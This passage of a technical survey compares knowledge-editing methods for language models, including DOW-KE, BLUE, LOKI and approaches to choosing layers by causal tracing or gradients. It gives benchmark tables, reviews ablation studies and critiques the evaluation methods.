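The updates of MEMIT and AlphaEdit are products of two matrices, Δ = RB. Each column of R is the change that the layer should write for one fact. B has one row per fact and depends on the edited keys K and the preservation constraint; in MEMIT it is Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹. When an input with key k reaches the layer, the layer adds the columns of R, weighted by the entries of Bk, so B determines how strongly the input triggers each fact's change.

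The target vector enters only through R. At every edited layer, DOW-KE keeps B and replaces R with a matrix of free variables, A. For each batch, it works as follows.

1. Compute B for every edited layer and hold it fixed.
2. Add the updates AB to all the edited layers at once and run the complete model on the edited prompts, with random text in front of them.
3. Compute the loss, which has the same two terms as the usual search for a target vector.
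4. Send the gradient back through the model, adjust A at every layer, and repeat from step 2.

Unlike that search, DOW-KE evaluates the loss on a model that already contains the weight changes. If the effect of a change at layer 4 shifts direction or interferes with another fact as it passes through later layers, the loss reflects this, and the optimiser can adjust any of the layers in response because no rule fixes each layer's share in advance.

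Keeping B also makes the problem much smaller. The output matrix of one Llama 3 layer has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, almost 59 million. For a batch of 100 facts, A has 4,096 × 100, or about 410,000.

However, B limits what the method can improve. For one fact at one layer, Bk equals the realisation ratio under MEMIT's formula, so DOW-KE doesn't raise this ratio and can only compensate with a larger column in A. B also fixes how much another key's output changes relative to the edited key's, so for an edit of the same size at that layer, DOW-KE disturbs the other key's output as much as MEMIT would. Its advantage must come from choosing a better direction for the change or from setting the strength separately for each fact and layer, which a single scaling factor can't do.

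DOW-KE protects existing knowledge on both sides of the update. On the input side, it finds the main directions along which ordinary keys vary and removes them from B. A threshold τ sets how much of the keys' total energy (the sum of the eigenvalues of C) these directions must cover. If a key lies entirely within them, Bk = 0 and the layer's output for that key stays the same whatever A is. As with AlphaEdit, this guarantee doesn't cover any part of a key outside the protected directions. On the output side, a second projection, Pₒᵤₜ, stops the update from changing the layer's output along the main directions of its outputs on unrelated text. The complete update is Δ = PₒᵤₜAB.

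DOW-KE also stops the direct gradient to A from positions before the subject when it computes the loss on the new answers. The loss depends on the answer at the end of the prompt, so the optimiser could otherwise lower it by changing the stream at those earlier positions. The model has not yet processed the subject's full name there, so those positions can't hold a fact about it. The update still acts at every position, including these.

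### Results for 2,000 edits

Chen and colleagues applied 2,000 edits in 20 batches of 100 and averaged DOW-KE's results over five runs. They copied the scores for AlphaEdit and for AlphaEdit combined with BLUE (called "BLUE" here) from earlier papers. They ran forward replay themselves because nobody had published results for it with successive batches.

| Model and method | Generalisation, CounterFact | Specificity, CounterFact | Combined score, CounterFact | Generalisation, zsRE | Specificity, zsRE | Combined score, zsRE |
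|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 67.9 | 84.6 | 91.1 | 32.6 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3, BLUE | 97.3 | 75.2 | 89.3 | 91.7 | 32.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3, forward replay | 94.9 | 68.4 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 32.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3, DOW-KE | 96.6 | 78.9 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 34.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 96.4 | 75.5 | 89.2 | 96.0 | 28.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-J, BLUE | 97.1 | 75.2 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 28.7 | 54.2 |
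| GPT-J, forward replay | 88.5 | 64.1 | 80.7 | 90.8 | 27.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-J, DOW-KE | 98.5 | 78.0 | 90.9 | 98.5 | 34.6 | 61.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 94.0 | 66.4 | 83.9 | 86.1 | 25.9 | 49.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, BLUE | 96.0 | 76.6 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, forward replay | 88.8 | 59.5 | 78.0 | 64.1 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, DOW-KE | 97.3 | 71.9 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

DOW-KE has the highest combined score in five of the six settings. The exception is GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, where BLUE's specificity is almost five points higher. This result may depend on the run. Li and colleagues used an unusually high value of their stabilising parameter α for GPT-2 XL. When Shuxin Liu and colleagues ran AlphaEdit with BLUE on that model, specificity was 69.1%, below DOW-KE's 71.9%.

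On CounterFact, DOW-KE's lead over BLUE is small for Llama 3 and GPT-J. Text that the models wrote about the subjects of the edits was slightly less consistent with the new facts under DOW-KE than under BLUE, scoring 31.6 against 33.8 on Llama 3 and 39.8 against 41.3 on GPT-J.

DOW-KE's larger lead on zsRE comes mainly from specificity, which this test measures as accuracy on unrelated questions. DOW-KE's specificity is higher than the unedited model's in every case, by two points on Llama 3, five on GPT-2 XL and seven on GPT-J. Optimising the weights on 2,000 short questions may have taught the models the expected form of an answer, which would improve accuracy but is still a side effect. Specificity strongly affects the combined score because that score is a harmonic mean and specificity is by far the lowest of its three components. If DOW-KE had BLUE's specificity on GPT-J, its lead in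 the combined score would fall from 6.9 points to 0.3. Its gains on zsRE paraphrases, five to six points over BLUE on Llama 3 and GPT-2 XL, are better evidence for the method.

The comparison also omits two strong competitors. MetaKE's combined score, calculated from the CounterFact results of Shuxin Liu and colleagues, is 91.2 on Llama 3, 90.3 on GPT-J and 87.4 on GPT-2 XL, nearly the same as DOW-KE's. Since MetaKE keeps a target vector, the similar scores suggest that feedback from an edited model matters more than removing the target. On zsRE paraphrases, DOW-KE beats MetaKE by about one point on GPT-J and four on the other two models.

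The comparison also omits ordinary MEMIT with stored keys. The MEMIT scores that Chen and colleagues copied for Llama 3 probably come from runs without stored keys. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT with stored keys reached a combined score of 90.9 on Llama 3, level with DOW-KE, but DOW-KE did better on GPT-J (90.9 against 88.9) and GPT-2 XL (87.7 against 82.7). These figures come from separate experiments, so differences of a point or less mean little.

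### The re-test of forward replay

Forward replay did much worse with successive batches than in its single-batch tests. On Llama 3, its CounterFact scores were about the same as AlphaEdit's. On GPT-J, it fell eight points behind AlphaEdit in generalisation and eleven in specificity. On GPT-2 XL, its zsRE efficacy was 73.5%, compared with 94.8% for AlphaEdit.

One possible reason is that forward replay puts most of the edit into the first layer, where large changes might accumulate over 20 batches. But BLUE also sets the whole edit as the first layer's target, and it did well in the same kind of sequence. The setup could instead be the cause. The paper's main text doesn't specify which weight formula the re-test used or whether it stored the keys of earlier batches. Storing those keys made a large difference to MEMIT.

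If the low scores represent the method fairly, they also weaken the case for judging editors by the unrealised fraction. In a single batch, forward replay with MEMIT left 3% of the gap and AlphaEdit left about 33%, yet AlphaEdit did as well or better after 20 batches.

### Which parts of DOW-KE matter

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of DOW-KE on Llama 3 with CounterFact. They started from a version of AlphaEdit that selects protected directions by the energy threshold, as DOW-KE does. To compare versions fairly, they scaled the directly optimised updates by 1.2, which brought specificity close to the baseline's.

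| Version | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit with the energy threshold | 90.1 | 77.6 |
| Weights optimised directly, scaled by 1.2 | 95.6 | 77.9 |
| Protection built into the optimisation, no scaling | 95.6 | 80.2 |
| Gradient restriction added (full DOW-KE) | 96.6 | 78.9 |

Direct optimisation raised generalisation by 5.5 points at nearly equal specificity. Scaling AlphaEdit's own updates by a global factor could not have done this, so the comparison supports the central idea of DOW-KE. Building the protection into the optimisation then added 2.4 points of specificity without affecting generalisation. The gradient restriction raised generalisation by one point but reduced specificity by 1.4, and it slightly lowered the combined score. Chen and colleagues kept it because it ties the update more closely to the subject.

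The baseline, AlphaEdit with the energy threshold, has a combined score of about 88, whereas the copied AlphaEdit result is 84.6. More than half of DOW-KE's 6.2-point lead over AlphaEdit on Llama 3 may therefore come from the different way of choosing protected directions, which needs no joint optimisation.

Changing the threshold has a large effect. These results include the output-side protection but not the gradient restriction:

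| Threshold τ | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 97.5 | 71.6 | 87.6 |
| 0.5 | 97.1 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 0.6 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 91.1 |
| 0.7 | 94.7 | 84.6 | 92.6 |

Specificity varies by 13 points across these settings, far more than the 3.6 points that separate DOW-KE from BLUE in the main comparison. That comparison appears to use τ = 0.6, so a higher threshold would have given DOW-KE a better combined score on Llama 3. With τ at 0.5, DOW-KE almost equals BLUE on efficacy and generalisation and scores 1.7 points higher on specificity. This is probably a fairer estimate of its advantage on this model.

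Removing the output-side protection lowered specificity at every threshold, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The protection improved generalisation slightly at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, but lowered it by about half a point at 0.6 and 0.7.

None of these tests isolates the division of work among the layers. Chen and colleagues describe it as a by-product of joint optimisation and state that they did not validate it separately. The optimiser might spread each edit over all five layers or put almost everything into one, and the published scores would be compatible with either. Reporting the size of each layer's contribution would show which happens. An experimenter could test whether the learned division improves the edits by repeating the optimisation with equal contributions from all layers, or with only one layer free to change.

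### LOKI: direct optimisation without fixed keys

Two months before DOW-KE, *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) also removed the target vector and optimised the weights directly. LOKI edits one fact at a time and has no equivalent of B, so its optimiser determines both what a layer writes and which inputs trigger the change. It chooses a new set of layers for each fact, three in the zsRE experiments, using a statistical measure of how strongly a layer's activations depend on the model's input and output.

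To protect existing knowledge, LOKI restricts updates to the null space of the output matrix W, the input directions for which W returns zero. This requires no statistics from a sample of ordinary text. Eskandar and colleagues estimate that collecting such statistics for all 32 layers of Llama 3 takes about 56 hours on an A100 processor, though by their figures the five layers that AlphaEdit edits would take about five hours.

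They justify the restriction with a theorem that, under simplifying assumptions, W returns zero for every direction that no training key used. Guaranteeing preservation would require the converse, that no training key used any direction for which W returns zero, and this generally doesn't hold. In Llama 3 the null space of W has at least 10,240 of the 14,336 input dimensions, and ordinary keys can have components in it. An update in those directions would change the model's output for such keys. The null space was closer to AlphaEdit's protected directions than a random subspace of the same size was, which supports the restriction as an approximation.

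After 1,000 single zsRE edits to Llama 3, LOKI's efficacy was 91%, its generalisation was 87%, and 88% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. The three scores averaged 89%, compared with 76% for AlphaEdit. When Eskandar and colleagues removed the null-space restriction, only 49% of unrelated answers stayed the same. When they used AlphaEdit's fixed layers instead of choosing layers for each fact, generalisation fell to 65%, but 86% of unrelated answers stayed the same.

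Nobody has compared the two methods directly, and their settings differ too much for the published scores to be comparable. LOKI made 1,000 separate updates, while DOW-KE made 20 updates of 100 facts each. The LOKI experiments show that optimising the weights directly isn't enough by itself. When the null-space restriction, the choice of layers for each fact and an extra term in the loss were all removed, efficacy was 66% and only 20% of unrelated answers were unchanged.

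## Choosing layers by causal tracing

Most editors follow MEMIT in using one fixed block of layers per model, whereas LOKI picks new layers for every fact. MEMIT chose its block by causal tracing, which adds noise to a prompt's subject and then restores one internal state at a time. Researchers have since disputed whether causal tracing helps in choosing which layers to edit.

### How Meng and colleagues selected the block

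Meng and colleagues traced 501 true statements that GPT-J completed correctly. They added Gaussian noise to the subject tokens' embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and they averaged the results over ten noise samples.

A restored state affects every module above it, so the basic test alone can't show which modules recall the fact. The test was therefore repeated twice at the last subject token, once with that token's attention modules frozen and once with its MLPs frozen. Freezing held the modules' outputs at their values from the noisy run, so the restored state could not affect them.

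Freezing the attention modules hardly changed the results. Freezing the MLPs removed much of the benefit of restoring an early state, which suggests that such a state helps mainly by triggering recall in the MLPs above it. This loss was largest at layers 3 to 8 and small after that, so Meng and colleagues selected those layers. The ROME study had used the same test to pick a single layer.

The test identifies a region of layers more reliably than its exact boundaries. The state after layer 4 already contains the output of layer 4's MLP, so freezing the MLPs at that point measures the contribution of layers 5 and above. Layer 4's own contribution is reflected in how much the loss shrinks from layer 3 to layer 4. If the loss were equally large at both layers, layer 4's MLP would probably matter little, but the rule would still select it.

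### Testing tracing fact by fact

The MEMIT measurements average over hundreds of statements. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether tracing also predicts where a particular fact is easiest to edit. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. For each one they traced the MLP outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and expressed the effect as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed. Many facts had their largest effect outside MEMIT's block, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. (They count layers from 1, so MEMIT's block is 4 to 9 in their numbering and ROME's usual layer is 6.)

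They then edited every fact with ROME at several layers, and scored each edit by the new answer's gain in probability as a fraction of the largest gain possible. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was slightly negative, at −0.13, though it should have been positive if tracing were a good guide to where to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

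In regressions predicting the edit success score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what layer choice explained.

ROME's average score was high at every layer except the last, so nearly all of the 94.7% of variance must come from its failure there. The figure doesn't show that the choice between an early and a middle layer matters much. It also means that there was little left for tracing to predict.

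Paraphrases are a fairer test because their scores vary more. The choice of edit layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's paraphrase scores, and adding the tracing effect explained another 2.4 percentage points. These figures don't show whether larger tracing effects go with better or worse edits. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the edited prompt, paraphrases and neighbouring facts, facts with larger tracing effects did somewhat worse at most layers, so choosing layers by tracing would often have meant editing a worse layer.

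### Five versions of the editing problem

Tracing restores a true answer, whereas an ordinary edit inserts a false one, so the mismatch might come from the difference between the two tasks. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four further tasks, each closer to tracing in some respect. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the five tasks are:

- Error injection, the ordinary edit, makes the model answer "Sweden".
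- Tracing reversal makes it give the answer that it gives when noise hides the subject.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain".
- Fact forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy, as in tracing.

The study tested four methods on each task: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table shows how many more percentage points of variance a regression explained when it included tracing results as well as the layer.

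| Task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from fact forcing, which has little practical use. Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the noisy input that fact forcing shares with tracing, because neither the choice of answer nor the direction of the change made much difference in the other tasks. Even in fact forcing, the layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance.

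Editing five layers did not improve the match between tracing effects and edit success, even though the edited layers could then be exactly the five that tracing restored. This matters for MEMIT because facts spread over several layers might have been a poor test of a single-layer editor. For 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, Hase and colleagues found that tracing improved the prediction of ROME's success by 0.2 points.

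The conclusion held for zsRE, for GPT-2 XL, for a tracing window of ten layers and for effects measured only at the last subject token. It also held when the method for locating facts set MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. These tests all edited one fact at a time, so they do not show whether tracing helps predict which layers can hold a large batch.

The best layer also depended on which side effect was measured. To test whether an edit damaged other knowledge about the same subject, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model continue prompts such as "Paris is a", then measured how much less probable those continuations became after the edit. Editing late layers generally did less damage by this measure, whereas the other scores tended to be better when earlier layers were edited.

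### Why late layers can still be worse on average

MEMIT's poor results at late layers are compatible with these near-zero correlations. Suppose that tracing locates most facts near layer 5 and a minority near layer 18, but that layer 5 is best for editing all of them. The average trace would then indicate the right region, while following each fact's own trace would move the minority to a worse layer. The regression includes the layer as a predictor, so it controls for any average advantage of early layers and measures only what the trace adds for the individual fact.

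Single traces also seem to be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for inspecting edits, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL. The traces pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20, and those for two wordings about the Space Needle pointed to layers 14 and 18. These are only a few examples, but an edit has to work for every wording, and a measure that varies this much between wordings can't identify one best layer for a fact. Averaging over hundreds of facts would cancel much of the variation and could still reveal a stable range of layers.

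Even when averaged, tracing effects don't always match edit efficacy across layers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of predicting the next one. They used MEMIT's algorithm to edit a window of four layers, moved the window through each model, and compared efficacy with the average tracing effect. The rank correlation across windows was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early and middle layers, while editing worked over a broad range of layers.

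A better way of locating facts would probably not have helped with Dream. Park and Jo also tried a gradient-based method and one that switched off groups of MLPs, and in Dream the results of each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those of tracing. They chose their layers by measuring edit success directly.

Tracing has been more reliable for choosing which token and module to edit than for choosing the layer. Park and Jo found that edits worked best at the last subject token, where tracing had located recall, and much less well at tokens after the subject. Meng and colleagues found that editing attention modules in GPT-J gave considerably worse results than editing MLPs. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing was useful for both choices.

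### What tracing may measure instead

Tracing shows where a model's internal states carry a fact while it reads a prompt, but editing requires knowing where a change would alter the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that these are different questions, since many layers may be able to supply a fact even though only some of them do.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how an edit can make a layer produce a new answer even if the layer never stored the old one. In GPT-2 models, an MLP's key is four times as long as its output, so the output matrix W maps at least three quarters of the directions in which the key can vary to zero. Those directions can still distinguish one subject from another, and an edit can connect one of them to the new output.

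To test this explanation, Makelov and colleagues looked for a change along a single direction of the key that would imitate a ROME edit. They found directions that imitated it closely in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the part of each direction that W maps to zero, the effect on the new answer almost disappeared. They measured only the edited prompt and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, so the account explains why edits succeed in so many layers but does not show that they generalise equally well in all of them.

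MEMIT's update formula fits this account because it does not depend on whether the layer stored the old fact. An edit's success depends instead on the realisation ratio and on how well later modules carry the change forward, neither of which tracing measures directly.

The traces also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding Gaussian noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the barely noticeable peak with swapped subjects.

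Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped subjects because noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data, though they don't claim that the noise results are false. Hase and colleagues did not test tracing with swapped subjects, so it might predict edit success better, but its much weaker peak gives little reason to expect this.

The width of the restored window can also move the peak. With a ten-layer window, the effect recorded for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the effect for layer 1 comes from restoring only five layers. Hase and colleagues found that this favours layer 5 over the layers before it. MEMIT's block of layers avoids this problem because it was chosen using the effects of restoring single states.

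A successful edit is also weak evidence that a layer stored the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. A simple intervention worked far better on 16 heads chosen by a localisation method than on random heads. When they optimised the intervention, it often worked just as well on random sets of 16 heads. Intervening on a single head matched fine-tuning the whole model for five of 24 heads chosen at random. The study tested truthfulness in attention heads rather than individual facts in MLPs, but the result counts against treating MEMIT's success in its block of layers as confirmation of the causal traces.

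### The case for localisation

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer the most substantial defence of localisation, but they abandon causal tracing. They argue that methods which measure only the final answer tend to select the parts of a model that extract a fact and put it into words. Editing those parts may leave the old fact intact for other parts to use. They instead looked for the MLPs that first add the fact to the subject's representation.

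To find the layers that handle fact lookup, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sports of 1,567 athletes from the model's internal states, and selected the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few classes, so for that dataset they traced which MLPs supplied information to the parts of the model that extract the answer. They then fine-tuned only the selected components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, on 16 or 64 facts. They compared this with alternatives including fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, and the whole model. The fact-lookup, causal-tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of parameters.

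The largest difference appeared when the test switched to multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes. Models edited in the fact-lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other selection of layers. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

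Hase and colleagues did not test with multiple-choice questions or retraining, so they could have missed this kind of benefit. But the advantage of the fact-lookup layers was small when the task was to relabel every athlete in one sport as a golfer. The experiments on these layers also used fine-tuning on small sets of facts, and nobody has shown that the same layers would improve a MEMIT update of thousands of facts.

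*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that take speech as input, edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. In the part of the model that processes audio, tracing led to the same layers, 27 to 29, for both the first and last words of the subject. The better result for the first word therefore supports using tracing to choose the word position, but not the layer. In the text part, both the layers and the positions differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

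### The blocks in current use

Recent papers mostly edit the same blocks in a given model. The table lists the blocks used in the 2025 and 2026 experiments described in earlier sections.

| Model | Layers in the block | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 13 to 17 | Li and colleagues (BLUE) |
| GPT-J | 3 to 8 | Li and colleagues (BLUE) |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 to 8 | Li and colleagues (BLUE), Wei Liu and colleagues (forward replay), Chen and colleagues (DOW-KE) |
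| Llama 2 13B | 30 to 34 | Li and colleagues (BLUE) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 to 7 | Maksimov and colleagues (MoTE) |

BLUE edits only the first and last layers of each block. Its GPT-J block is the one Meng and colleagues selected by tracing, and its GPT-2 XL block includes layer 15, where the ROME study found its largest effect. Researchers also reuse layer settings from shared code. Wei Liu and colleagues took their layers from the EasyEdit collection, and Benz and colleagues used its default of layer 17 for a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL. Benz and colleagues' own trace of the edited fact pointed to layer 7, but editing that layer gave similar results.

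Park and Jo used causal tracing to confirm that, in Llama 3, the MLPs in early and middle layers matter most at the last subject token. This supports roughly where the block sits, but doesn't show that layers 4 to 8 are the best choice. When Yoon and colleagues edited single layers of Llama 3, layer 1 did best. The late block in Llama 2 13B is much harder to justify on these grounds.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention modules contribute more than MLPs to recall at the last subject token in Qwen-based models. Park and Jo also found an early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but it was secondary, and the MLPs were still the main site. Even if attention contributes more to recall, MoTE's results on Qwen3-30B-A3B show that editing the MLPs can work in a Qwen model.

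## Choosing layers by direct trial, by gradient or fact by fact

Causal tracing is little help in predicting which layer will suit a particular edit, so several 2026 papers use other methods to choose layers. The most direct method is to write the same facts into different layers and compare the results.

### Trying every block of four layers

Park and Jo searched this way in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 500 CounterFact facts in one batch into each possible block of four adjacent layers (29 blocks in a 32-layer model). They ranked the blocks by efficacy and by generalisation, added the two ranks, and chose the block with the best total, using efficacy to break ties.

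The search selected layers 4 to 7 for LLaDA and Dream, 7 to 10 for Qwen2.5 and 1 to 4 for Llama 3. The Llama 3 block shares only layer 4 with the usual block of 4 to 8, and it outranked layers 4 to 7 and 5 to 8, which were also candidates. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that layer 1 is the best single layer to edit in Llama 3.

Park and Jo left specificity out of the ranking because the blocks with the highest specificity tended to under-edit. A block where every edit failed would preserve neighbouring facts perfectly, so a ranking that included specificity might select it. But without specificity, the ranking doesn't account for side effects, so two blocks with equal efficacy and generalisation tie even if one disturbs twice as many neighbouring facts.

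The ranking may favour blocks where editing does more harm. Park and Jo tuned only the choice of layers, not the preservation constant λ, and the same λ allows stronger edits at some layers than at others. Stronger edits usually raise both of the ranked scores and lower specificity. Yoon and colleagues found at layer 1 of Llama 3 that setting λ too low can produce high efficacy but cause avoidable damage. A safer rule would require a minimum efficacy and then choose the block with the best specificity.

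Editing the selected blocks did not reduce overall specificity, measured here as how often the original answer appears in the generated text. It rose from 18% to 19% in LLaDA and from 17% to 20% in Dream. This measure is coarse, though, because the total can rise slightly even if the model loses some facts it knew before.

Park and Jo ran a smaller search on three more diffusion models, with 100 facts and five blocks. Each entry gives efficacy, then generalisation.

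| Block | LLaDA-1.5 | DiffuLLaMA | DiffuGPT-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 3 | 89, 48 | 93, 57 | 81, 41 |
| Layers 2 to 5 | 95, 57 | 96, 67 | 81, 46 |
| Layers 4 to 7 | 95, 59 | 94, 58 | 84, 51 |
| Layers 6 to 9 | 95, 56 | 91, 47 | 91, 52 |
| Layers 8 to 11 | 94, 53 | 86, 42 | 89, 39 |

One point of efficacy equals one fact in this test, so the four later blocks in LLaDA-1.5 are practically equal on the edited prompt. The blocks differ more clearly on paraphrases, by up to 25 points in DiffuLLaMA.

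A full search is expensive. Besides the edits themselves, it needs a preservation matrix for every layer instead of for a single block.

### How much a fixed layer loses

Searching for one block of layers assumes that the same layers suit every fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this assumption for single layers in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* by editing each fact separately at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They used R-ROME, a version of ROME that computes the edited key more consistently. They recorded the layer with the highest efficacy for each fact and the layer with the highest average efficacy for each dataset. They call a fixed layer "golden" if using it for every fact works about as well as using the best layer for each fact.

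Efficacy here is the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. The next table covers three of the five datasets. WikiBio edits insert long statements about people.

| Model | zsRE, best per fact | zsRE, best fixed | WikiBio, best per fact | WikiBio, best fixed | CounterFact, best per fact | CounterFact, best fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
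| GPT-2 XL | 100.00 | 99.93 | 88.97 | 82.56 | 100.00 | 98.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.91 | 96.67 | 100.00 | 99.12 | 100.00 | 99.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.97 | 97.63 | 92.96 | 85.38 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The gap was statistically significant in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but it was usually small. It exceeded six points only on WikiBio, in GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3.

The per-fact scores also overstate what a selection rule could achieve, because they use the best of many attempts, chosen after the results are known. If each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers worked on a random 90% of facts, picking the best layer for each fact afterwards would give almost 100% success, even though no fact had a layer that especially suited it. The gaps are small despite this overstatement, which is good evidence that a fixed layer is enough for single edits tested on the edited prompt. However, the scores are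 close to their maximum, so layers could not differ much on this test.

Datta and colleagues tested whether a small sample could identify the layer by choosing it on about 10% of each dataset and evaluating it on the rest. In 14 of 15 cases, efficacy was within 1.6 points of the best fixed layer's. The exception was Gemma 3 on zsRE, where efficacy was 4.4 points lower.

They conclude that golden layers depend on the model and hardly at all on the data. This fits GPT-2 XL, where the best layer stayed between 15 and 19, but the best layer ranged from 4 to 19 in Llama 2 and from 13 to 35 in Gemma 3. It may be more accurate to say that many layers are good enough for short facts. The choice of layer matters more for long statements. On WikiBio, Llama 2's efficacy was 84.0% with a layer chosen using CounterFact and 98.4% with one chosen using WikiBio itself. In Gemma 3, the figures were 68.1%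 and 85.2%.

The best layer also depends on the measure. In GPT-2 XL, edits at layer 47, the last layer, changed predictions on unrelated prompts the least on all five datasets. ROME edits to the last layer often fail, which illustrates Park and Jo's concern about specificity. In Gemma 3, the best layer for CounterFact was 35 by efficacy, 40 by generalisation and 0 by specificity.

### Estimating the layer from gradients

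Datta and colleagues also propose Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), a method for finding golden layers without making any edits. It compares how training on the old and new answers would change each layer's weights.

1. For each fact in a small sample, compute the loss on the prompt with its old answer, and the gradient g of this loss with respect to each layer's MLP weights.
2. Do the same with the new answer to get a second gradient, g′.
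3. At each layer, take the inner product gᵀg′ and add up the results over all facts.
4. Discard layers with outlying scores, and choose the remaining layer with the highest score.

A high score means both gradients are large and point in similar directions. To justify the score, Datta and colleagues estimate the weight change that an edit needs. To first order, the smallest change that lowers the loss on the new answer by δ has length δ/‖g′‖. Let φ be the inner product of g and g′, and let G be the largest value of ‖g‖ at any layer. Since φ cannot exceed ‖g‖‖g′‖, the required change is at most δG/φ, and this upper bound decreases as φ increases.

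This argument doesn't explain why the old answer should help. The exact minimum, δ/‖g′‖, depends only on the new answer, so an editor who wanted the smallest change could choose the layer with the largest g′. Datta and colleagues tested that rule on WikiBio. It matched LGA in Llama 2 and Gemma 3, but in GPT-2 XL its efficacy was 40.6% against LGA's 74.8%. The old answer's gradient therefore seems useful for a reason outside the derivation. The derivation also gives no reason to discard outliers, since it implies that the layer with the highest score is best. The score also leaves out the preservation matrix, which determines how much of a requested change ROME's and MEMIT's formulas can make with little disturbance to other outputs.

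The next table compares LGA with causal tracing and with the average of three randomly chosen layers, using R-ROME on zsRE. Specificity is the share of predictions on unrelated questions that stayed the same.

| Model | Choice of layer | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.4 | 59.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 96.7 | 74.7 | 96.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | LGA | 98.5 | 81.5 | 95.4 |
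| Llama 2 7B | Random | 95.8 | 81.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Tracing | 95.9 | 88.6 | 99.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | LGA | 96.3 | 89.9 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Random | 82.0 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Tracing | 85.8 | 70.4 | 94.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | LGA | 95.4 | 88.0 | 77.4 |

LGA improved generalisation in all three models, but in Gemma 3 it lowered specificity by 17 points compared with tracing. The combined score still favoured LGA in Gemma 3 because the score is a plain average, so gains on the edited fact offset damage elsewhere.

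LGA doesn't always find the best fixed layer. On WikiBio, the layer it chose in GPT-2 XL scored almost eight points lower in efficacy than the best layer, though six points higher than the layer chosen by tracing. Its main practical advantage is speed, since it ran about 30 to 60 times as fast as editing every layer. The evidence for LGA on repeated edits is limited because the sequences contained only ten facts.

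### Learned selection in HiEdit

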